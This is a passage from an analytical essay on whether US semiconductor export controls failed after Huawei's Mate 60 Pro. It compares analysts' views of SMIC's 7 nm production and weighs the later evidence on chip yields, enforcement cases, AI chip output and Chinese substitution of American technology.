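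Thompson's figures describe a company that had EUV, so they do not test the SemiAnalysis estimate that making 5 nm chips without it would cost only about 20 percent more. Both could be right, because a subsidised company can make chips that would be too expensive for an unsubsidised one. Their real disagreement is about whether the cost would stop China.

Thompson also thought that the phone might harm China's own plans. ChinaTalk quotes his September newsletter, in which he calls the phone "a short-term propaganda victory". SMEE, the Chinese lithography company, was working on machines that use 248 nm light, which the industry had introduced around the turn of the century. To become independent, China would have to advance from that level, which might take 15 years. Thompson saw a risk for Beijing that leaders who already had a 7 nm chip would not have the patience for this.

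Tim Culpan, a Bloomberg columnist, wrote that the chip showed the controls to be "porous, not useless", a phrase that Allen quotes. Culpan compared the policy with a ban on jet engines that can reach 100 knots, which an aircraft maker could get round, wastefully, by fitting four weaker engines. The economics blogger Noah Smith includes the comparison in his Noahpinion post *Who's afraid of the Huawei Mate 60 Pro?*, where he makes a broader case for patience.

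Smith took his model from the Cold War. According to Chris Miller's history *Chip War*, Soviet engineers could copy the most advanced American chips but could not reliably mass-produce them. Smith expected the controls to slow China in a similar way. If Huawei reached each generation late, its products would be slightly worse and it would lose customers, so it would have less revenue and learn less from competing abroad. Allen told The Wire China that Taiwan, Japan and South Korea had directed their chip subsidies to companies that succeeded in exporting, so officials did not have to judge the technology themselves. He said China could not easily do the same, although its home market was large enough to support production on an economic scale.

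Smith was less confident than Thompson that cost would be a barrier. He saw no reason Beijing could not subsidise 7 nm chips, and perhaps eventually 5 nm ones, as it had subsidised Huawei's network equipment. He also agreed with a reader that a company needs much more than a year to turn a new process into a chip and then into a phone, so the October 2022 rules, less than a year old, could hardly have stopped this one. That is a good argument against treating the phone as a test of those rules, but it does not apply to the earlier listings of Huawei and SMIC. Smith still wanted Washington to keep tightening the controls as it found gaps.

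Hogan, a trade researcher at the Peterson Institute, went furthest and called the episode a win for the United States. She thought it unrealistic to expect a company that could already make 7 nm chips to go backwards, and proposed judging the controls by how much they impeded it. SMIC was still working on its 7 nm yield, and she would have been far more alarmed to see it pursuing 5 nm. She also argued that SMIC could not mass-produce the chip, noting that the phone had sold out almost at once, which suggested a small stock. This evidence was weaker, because strong demand could have had the same effect.

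She also warned against blanket restrictions. The United States has less of a monopoly on older equipment than on the most advanced kind, so China could buy more of it elsewhere while American companies lost sales.

The Biden administration made a similar point about scale. At a House hearing on 19 September, Representative Darrell Issa told Raimondo that the launch had "bushwhacked" her. According to the hearing record, *Chips on the Table* (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2024), she replied that she had been upset, and that the only good news, if there was any, was that "we don't have any evidence that they can manufacture seven nanometer at scale". She would not discuss particular investigations, but promised that her department looked into all credible evidence of evasion. Later in the hearing she said that American investment at home, which she called playing offence,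 mattered much more than such defensive measures.

Raimondo did not define "at scale", and her department's lack of evidence three weeks after the launch did not indicate that SMIC was making few chips. One industry source gave Allen a figure that implied around 12,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, enough for tens of millions of phones a year.

Allen agreed with the calmer analysts that SMIC's progress was unsurprising and that the lack of EUV still limited the company. But he judged the controls by the administration's own aim of pushing Chinese chipmaking backwards, and by that measure they had failed so far. In his CSIS report he acknowledged that the costs the controls imposed on China had some strategic value, but called this "an unsatisfying outcome" for people who had hoped for more.

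### The controls were pushing China to replace American technology

Paul Triolo thought the most important effect of the controls was on what Chinese companies chose to buy. He wrote in American Affairs that they had previously bought the best equipment available, like their competitors elsewhere. A study linked to Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, had set targets for domestic chip production, but he called these wildly unrealistic and said companies largely ignored them. By 2023 the companies were under pressure to favour Chinese suppliers, though industry experts told him the companies would still rather have the best tools.

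Triolo said chipmakers would keep using their Western machines for as long as they could while testing Chinese ones alongside them. They would set up production lines largely free of Western equipment at 40 nm, then 28 nm, and eventually 7 nm. He expected this to take years and thought it might not succeed. Western toolmakers would probably lose the most, as a market they had dominated gradually closed to them.

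Allen's evidence supports part of this account but dates the change earlier. The memory maker YMTC started replacing American suppliers in 2019, after the United States acted against the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei. China set up its main state chip fund in 2014, before any of these controls, so Beijing already wanted its own chip industry. The controls gave private companies a stronger reason to cooperate. The ten largest Chinese makers of chip equipment increased their revenue by 39 percent in the first half of 2023, according to a Chinese consultancy that Allen cites, but it is difficult to measure how much the controls contributed because nobody can observe what the companies would have sold without them.

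*Huawei’s new Mate 60 phones are a lesson in unintended consequences* (2023), published by The Strategist on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's website, accepts this diagnosis but draws the opposite lesson. It argues that the sanctions "fuelled innovation" in China, but that lifting them would only help China move faster and would not bring Chinese customers back. It therefore calls for tighter controls and better enforcement. It also predicts 5 nm chips by 2025 or 2026, but this date and the article's cost figures are so close to those of SemiAnalysis that they should not count as a separate forecast.

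Smith replied that Beijing did not act as if the controls helped it. Chinese officials complained about them constantly, and shortly before the G20 summit in September 2023 China suggested acting on climate change in exchange for an end to them. He also noted that one of the people who said controls spur Chinese innovation was the chief executive of ASML, which wanted to keep selling to China. Smith's reply counts against the view that the controls benefit China overall. It is weaker against Triolo's view that they hurt Chinese companies now but make them less dependent later, because a government could reasonably object to the immediate harm even if it expected to gain in the end.

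By 2026 Triolo was more critical. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, an essay for the Asia Society, he argued that the controls had brought rapid substitution in China and that Chinese toolmakers were now competing with American ones in other countries. He wrote that American companies had lost revenue that paid for research, and could no longer see what was happening inside Chinese fabs because the rules had forced them to withdraw their staff. He also complained that officials had never done a cost-benefit analysis of the October 2022 rules. He cited a November 2024 paper from CSIS, Allen's own institution, which concluded that the controls risked reducing American companies' market share and speeding up China's relative progress.

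Triolo also blames the controls for China's restrictions on rare earths, metals used in the magnets in cars, electronics and missile guidance systems. China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and the magnets made from them on 4 April 2025. The chip controls may have contributed, but they were at most one of the causes, because President Trump had announced sweeping tariffs on Chinese goods two days earlier.

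Triolo proposes a sliding scale, under which Washington would let companies sell China chips that are some way behind the best and regularly raise the limit as the technology improves. This would revive much of the older policy that Sullivan abandoned in 2022. Triolo is a partner at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, a consultancy that advises international companies, many of which would gain from looser rules. In a note to the essay, the Asia Society's editors give the opposing case that advanced computing could shape future military balances, so limiting China's access may be prudent even at a high economic cost.

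Like Triolo, Allen thought the controls had spurred China to try to replace American technology. In the CSIS report, he was unsure whether China would subsidise an uncompetitive chip industry forever, as the Soviet Union had, or build one that could support itself, as it had with cars and solar cells. He wanted to make the replacement harder by denying help to Chinese toolmakers, while Triolo wanted to give Chinese companies less reason to attempt it.

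| Reading | What the chip shows | What Washington should do |
|---|---|---|
| The controls have failed | SMIC can make 7 nm chips in volume with equipment that the rules let it buy | Restrict many more kinds of equipment and materials, or put full sanctions on SMIC and Huawei |
| The chip was predictable and the controls still work | SMIC used machines and skills it already had, and still lacks EUV | Keep EUV out of China, close gaps as they appear, and avoid overreacting |
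| The controls drive China to replace US technology | Pressure from Washington has given Chinese companies a reason to work together and buy at home | Control only the most advanced technology and adjust the limits regularly, according to Triolo; tighten the rules, according to the Strategist article |
| Allen | The controls limit China beyond 7 nm but did not push SMIC backwards, and they encouraged stockpiling and replacement | Bring in more allies, stop helping Chinese toolmakers, and improve intelligence and enforcement |

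## The points in dispute and the evidence since

Much of the argument in 2023 was about facts that few people outside China could check, such as how many of SMIC's chips worked and how it had obtained its machines. Later teardowns, an American enforcement case and estimates of Huawei's output have provided some of this information.

### Whether SMIC could produce at scale and go beyond 7 nm

Hogan doubted that SMIC could mass-produce 7 nm chips and Raimondo had seen no evidence of it, while Allen and SemiAnalysis thought SMIC was already doing so. Much depended on the yield. Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, so a large chip is more likely to catch one than a small chip. A simple formula estimates the share of chips that escape:

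yield ≈ exp(−D × A)

Here D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. Patel and colleagues had heard in 2023 that SMIC's D was about 0.14. For the Kirin 9000S, with an area of 1.07 cm², that gives a yield of about 86 percent. The 50 percent yield that Allen's sources reported would require a D of about 0.65, more than four times as high.

Both figures could be right, because the formula does not account for chips that work but run too slowly or use too much power. SemiAnalysis called the share of working chips that meet speed and power requirements the more important number, but did not know it. If 86 percent of the chips were free of defects and only 50 percent were usable, about four in ten of the working chips must have failed to meet those requirements. SemiAnalysis was reassured by user reports that Mate 60 Pro phones performed similarly to one another,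 but Huawei could have achieved that by discarding many slow chips.

In his March 2025 CSIS report, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Allen cited sources who put SMIC's yield at 50 to 70 percent for phone chips and about 20 percent for the processor die in Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip. That die measures 6.66 cm², which implies a defect density (D) of about 0.24 per cm². The same D would give a yield of about 71 percent for the Kirin 9020, a later phone chip of roughly 1.4 cm². The Financial Times had reported a yield of 40 percent for AI chips, close to what SemiAnalysis's D of 0.14 would predict. Allen's sources rejected the 40 percent figure, and he suggested that it might include chips with reduced performance. The remaining disagreement is much smaller than the one in 2023, and the estimates of 10 or 15 percent for the phone chip now look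 far too low.

SMIC expanded more slowly than SemiAnalysis had expected. *Wafer Wars* (Patel, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reported that SMIC's 7 nm capacity was approaching 20,000 wafers per month, and Allen gave the same figure for production about 17 months later. According to his sources, SMIC had enough lithography machines for 85,000 wafers per month at its two advanced fabs, but was short of American tools for etching, deposition, inspection and measurement. SemiAnalysis's 2023 estimate of 30,000 missed this bottleneck because it counted only lithography machines. The American controls were therefore slowing SMIC but had not stopped it.

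Both sources expected faster growth after that. Allen reported a target of 50,000 wafers per month at 7 nm by the end of 2025. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) forecast 45,000 at 7 nm and below by then, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

Huawei's sales leave little doubt that its Kirin chips are being made in volume. In October 2026 the company said it had shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. The count is Huawei's own and is not limited to phones. That is a little over 30 million products a year, somewhat below the 38 million that Allen's 2023 figures implied and far below the 60 million phones Huawei had hoped to sell in 2024. At 550 chips per wafer and a 50 percent yield, SMIC would have needed only about 10,000 wafers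 a month to supply them.

Progress beyond 7 nm has been slower. SemiAnalysis had forecast a true 5 nm chip, assuming that SMIC's next process, N+3, would fit more than 130 million transistors into a square millimetre. Huawei released a chip made with N+3, the Kirin 9030, and SemiAnalysis took it apart in its own laboratory. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports a measured density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre and classes N+3 as a third-generation 7 nm process. TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses some EUV, has 107.7 million.

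SMIC reached this density by adding manufacturing steps. The finest wires on the Kirin 9030 repeat every 32.5 nm, closer than the 36 nm in Intel's latest laptop processors. To make them, SMIC appears to have used quadruple patterning, in which a chipmaker coats the sides of each printed line, keeps the coatings as new lines, and then repeats the process. TSMC's N6 needs only double patterning.

The density did not bring comparable efficiency. Apple's low-power core does 20 percent more integer work than Huawei's fastest core and draws 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. Some of that gap comes from Apple's core design and some from the newer TSMC processes that Apple uses. STEEL Team and colleagues think SMIC could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre with a future N+4 process, but they think this step would be harder than the last.

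Huawei's newest chip, the Kirin 9050, is the first mass-produced chip with LogicFolding, Huawei's name for splitting a block of circuits across layers of silicon and bonding the layers together. Huawei says the chip's transistor density is 53.5 percent higher than the previous Kirin's and that its large processor cores are 41 percent more efficient. The density figure is not evidence that SMIC can print finer circuits, because Huawei counts the transistors in every layer stacked over the same area.

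Allen and SemiAnalysis were therefore right that SMIC could produce chips in volume, but Thompson and Hogan have so far been more accurate about what would come after 7 nm.

### Whether anyone broke the law

Allen could not establish in 2023 whether SMIC had bought its equipment legally, because his sources disagreed.

The clearest official finding since then concerns Applied Materials, a California toolmaker. In February 2026 the company and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million for exporting ion implanters without a licence. These machines shoot charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts. BIS (2026) did not name the Chinese buyer, but Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026) identifies it as SMIC. The law firm counts 56 shipments or attempted shipments, worth about $126 million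 in total. The penalty was twice that amount, the legal maximum.

Applied Materials had started building the machines in the United States and finished them in South Korea. It argued that the Korean work made them foreign goods. BIS rejected this because the Korean stage added few or no foreign parts. One of the gaps Allen described was that American firms avoided the SMIC listing by building machines abroad. The ruling narrows this gap but doesn't cover machines built abroad from the start.

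The shipments took place between November 2020 and July 2022, before the October 7 controls existed. They went to SMIC under its own name, and the case concerned where the machines came from, not a false statement by the buyer. The settlement is therefore not evidence on Allen's question about diversion through shell companies under the later rules. The sum is also small next to the nearly $42 billion in licences that BIS had approved for SMIC's suppliers.

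The evidence of later deception is more direct, but it comes from anonymous sources. They told CSIS that two Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, had bought American tools after promising to use them only for chips less advanced than 14 nm and denying any link to Huawei. The sources said the two companies sold idle tools to SMIC between late 2024 and early 2025, and that SMIC put them in its most advanced fab. Tools from a Huawei fab in Dongguan went there too. If this is true, it largely explains how SMIC planned to overcome its shortage of American equipment.

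SMIC's buildings also make it easy to divert tools. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, used satellite images to show an enclosed bridge between two SMIC fabs, through which an automated track can carry wafers. One fab was on the Entity List and made advanced chips, while the other was free to import many tools because it officially made older chips. The bridge means that SMIC could use the second fab's tools on advanced wafers without moving any machines, but it doesn't prove that SMIC did.

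### How the rules changed

The October 2023 rules tightened the controls on lithography, but less than Allen first suggested. For machines like ASML's NXT:1980i, BIS lowered the usual 25 percent threshold for American content to zero, but only if the buyer would use the machine for advanced chips. Patel and colleagues pointed out that SMIC could still get these machines for every fab except SN1 and SN2, and ASML said the change affected only "a handful of fabs". BIS still relied on the kind of end-use control that Allen had criticised.

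In December 2024, BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to all of China. HBM consists of stacks of memory dies that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. Bloomberg had reported the plan in August, which gave Chinese buyers four months to stockpile. Samsung alone shipped 7 million stacks to China in the month between the announcement and enforcement, according to Patel and colleagues. Allen had warned in 2023 about giving companies time to prepare, and he called this episode "attacking without the surprise".

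The Foundry Rule of January 2025 made it much harder for Chinese designers to order advanced chips from foreign foundries through shell companies. It presumes that such chips need a licence unless the designer is on an approved list, and BIS reduced the ways around that presumption with a second rule in November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. These measures limit China's access to foreign chips and computing power but do little about the machines inside SMIC's fabs.

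Washington has only partly followed Allen's recommendations. Japan and the Netherlands adopted lists of restricted equipment similar to the American one, but by late 2024 they had not matched the US Entity List or end-use controls. A year later SemiAnalysis was still calling for South Korea's cooperation, and complained that allied rules often came six months after the American ones or not at all. Allen had also asked for better enforcement, but in 2025 he reported that BIS had fewer than 600 employees and a budget just under $200 million for all its work worldwide, and that the Justice Department had disbanded a unit that prosecuted companies for evading export controls.

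### Whether the phone chip led to competitive AI chips

Allen and SemiAnalysis both expected SMIC's 7 nm lines to make large numbers of AI chips. Huawei did get large numbers, but at first they came mostly from TSMC in Taiwan. Shell companies ordered Ascend dies from TSMC and passed them to Huawei, violating the US controls. Officials told Allen that Huawei had received more than 2 million dies this way, and Patel and colleagues put the number at 2.9 million. They estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, and say the totals would have been much lower without TSMC's dies. Most of the 2025 chips were the Ascend 910C, which combines two 910B dies.

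SMIC's low yield on large dies also makes Allen's 2023 estimate of perhaps 10 million AI chips a year from 35,000 WPM look too high. In 2025 he estimated that a wafer holds about 80 Ascend dies, of which 16 work fully:

35,000 × 16 × 12 ≈ 6.7 million dies a year

That is enough for about 3.4 million 910Cs, before subtracting the quarter that fail when Huawei joins the dies and memory. SMIC would also have to stop making phone chips.

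By late 2025 the main shortage was memory, not processors. China had acquired about 13 million foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips. SemiAnalysis expected these stacks to run out and thought CXMT, China's largest memory maker, could supply enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 more chips in 2026, so it predicted that Huawei's output would fall.

Huawei appears to have avoided the fall by changing its designs. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. It expects half of them to use slower memory instead of HBM, and only about 240,000 to use Chinese-made HBM. Huawei also shrank each processor die from about 665 mm² to 400 mm², probably to raise the yield. At the defect density of 0.24 per cm² that Allen's figures imply, this change would raise the yield from 20 to 38 percent.

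Huawei's chips remain well behind Nvidia's. The most powerful version of the Ascend 950, Huawei's 2026 model, has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will equal 880,000 H100s in computing power, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. Software widens the gap. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried to train a model on Ascend chips with Huawei engineers on site, could not complete a run, and went back to Nvidia chips. Huawei's best answer is to connect more chips, and it planned to ship systems of up to 8,192 by the end of 2026. It has not published the figures needed to judge how well the chips in these systems exchange data.

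DeepSeek also prompted Allen's 2025 paper. In January of that year, it released a model that many commentators took as proof that the controls had failed. Allen agreed that the first AI chip rules had been flawed, since DeepSeek had legally bought the H800s it said it had used to train the model's predecessor. But he was more positive about the controls than he had been in 2023. He argued that they had given the United States more time and that their largest effects were still to come, because American companies would keep moving to better chips while SMIC stayed near 7 nm. He also credited the 2020 rules with cutting off Huawei's Ascend chips just as Chinese government agencies were under orders to replace foreign technology.

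Allen still criticized strict rules with large loopholes, but he had come to expect less from even good rules. He thought they could "at best slow and disrupt" China's efforts, and that it was unrealistic to expect an American lead in AI of more than a year or two. Production figures since then support his view that Huawei would have millions of chips but would not soon match Nvidia.

### Whether the controls sped up replacement

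Triolo argued that the controls had pushed Chinese companies to replace American technology. *Backfire* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, goes further, arguing that Huawei is more innovative than it was before the United States restricted its supplies. Chip design software offers some support for this view, since Huawei lost access to updates for the American programs and has still released several generations of phone chips. STEEL Team and colleagues write that the restrictions forced Huawei, SMIC and Chinese universities to build their own tools. SMIC is also spreading its knowledge by licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong on the government's orders.

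Equipment has been much harder to replace. Industry experts told Allen in 2023 that Chinese toolmakers together could not supply even 10 percent of the types of advanced equipment that a 7 nm fab needs. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's network of fabs was on course to spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer. More than half of the equipment came from American companies. In February 2025 Ren Zhengfei told President Xi Jinping that he was leading more than 2,000 companies in an effort to make China over 70 percent self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028. Even if the effort met that target, China would still rely on foreign suppliers for a good deal of the chain.

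The purchases also complicate the claim that the controls have cost American toolmakers revenue. The two years after October 2022 were among their best ever, mainly because of sales to China, though some of the buying was stockpiling. The sales may also be helping Chinese toolmakers, who install their machines next to Western ones and calibrate them by running the same experiments on both.

Nobody can measure how much the controls sped up replacement without knowing what China would have done otherwise. Chinese companies took over the solar panel and battery markets without any comparable American ban. Allen's claim that China might already lead in AI if there had been no controls has the same weakness, since nobody can observe what would have happened.

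Comparing Chinese companies with each other does not isolate the effect of the controls, because the controls can also change the behaviour of companies that are not on the Entity List. As of September 2025, the United States had not listed CXMT, and the company was still catching up quickly with foreign memory makers. But CXMT had expected to be listed and had stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024.
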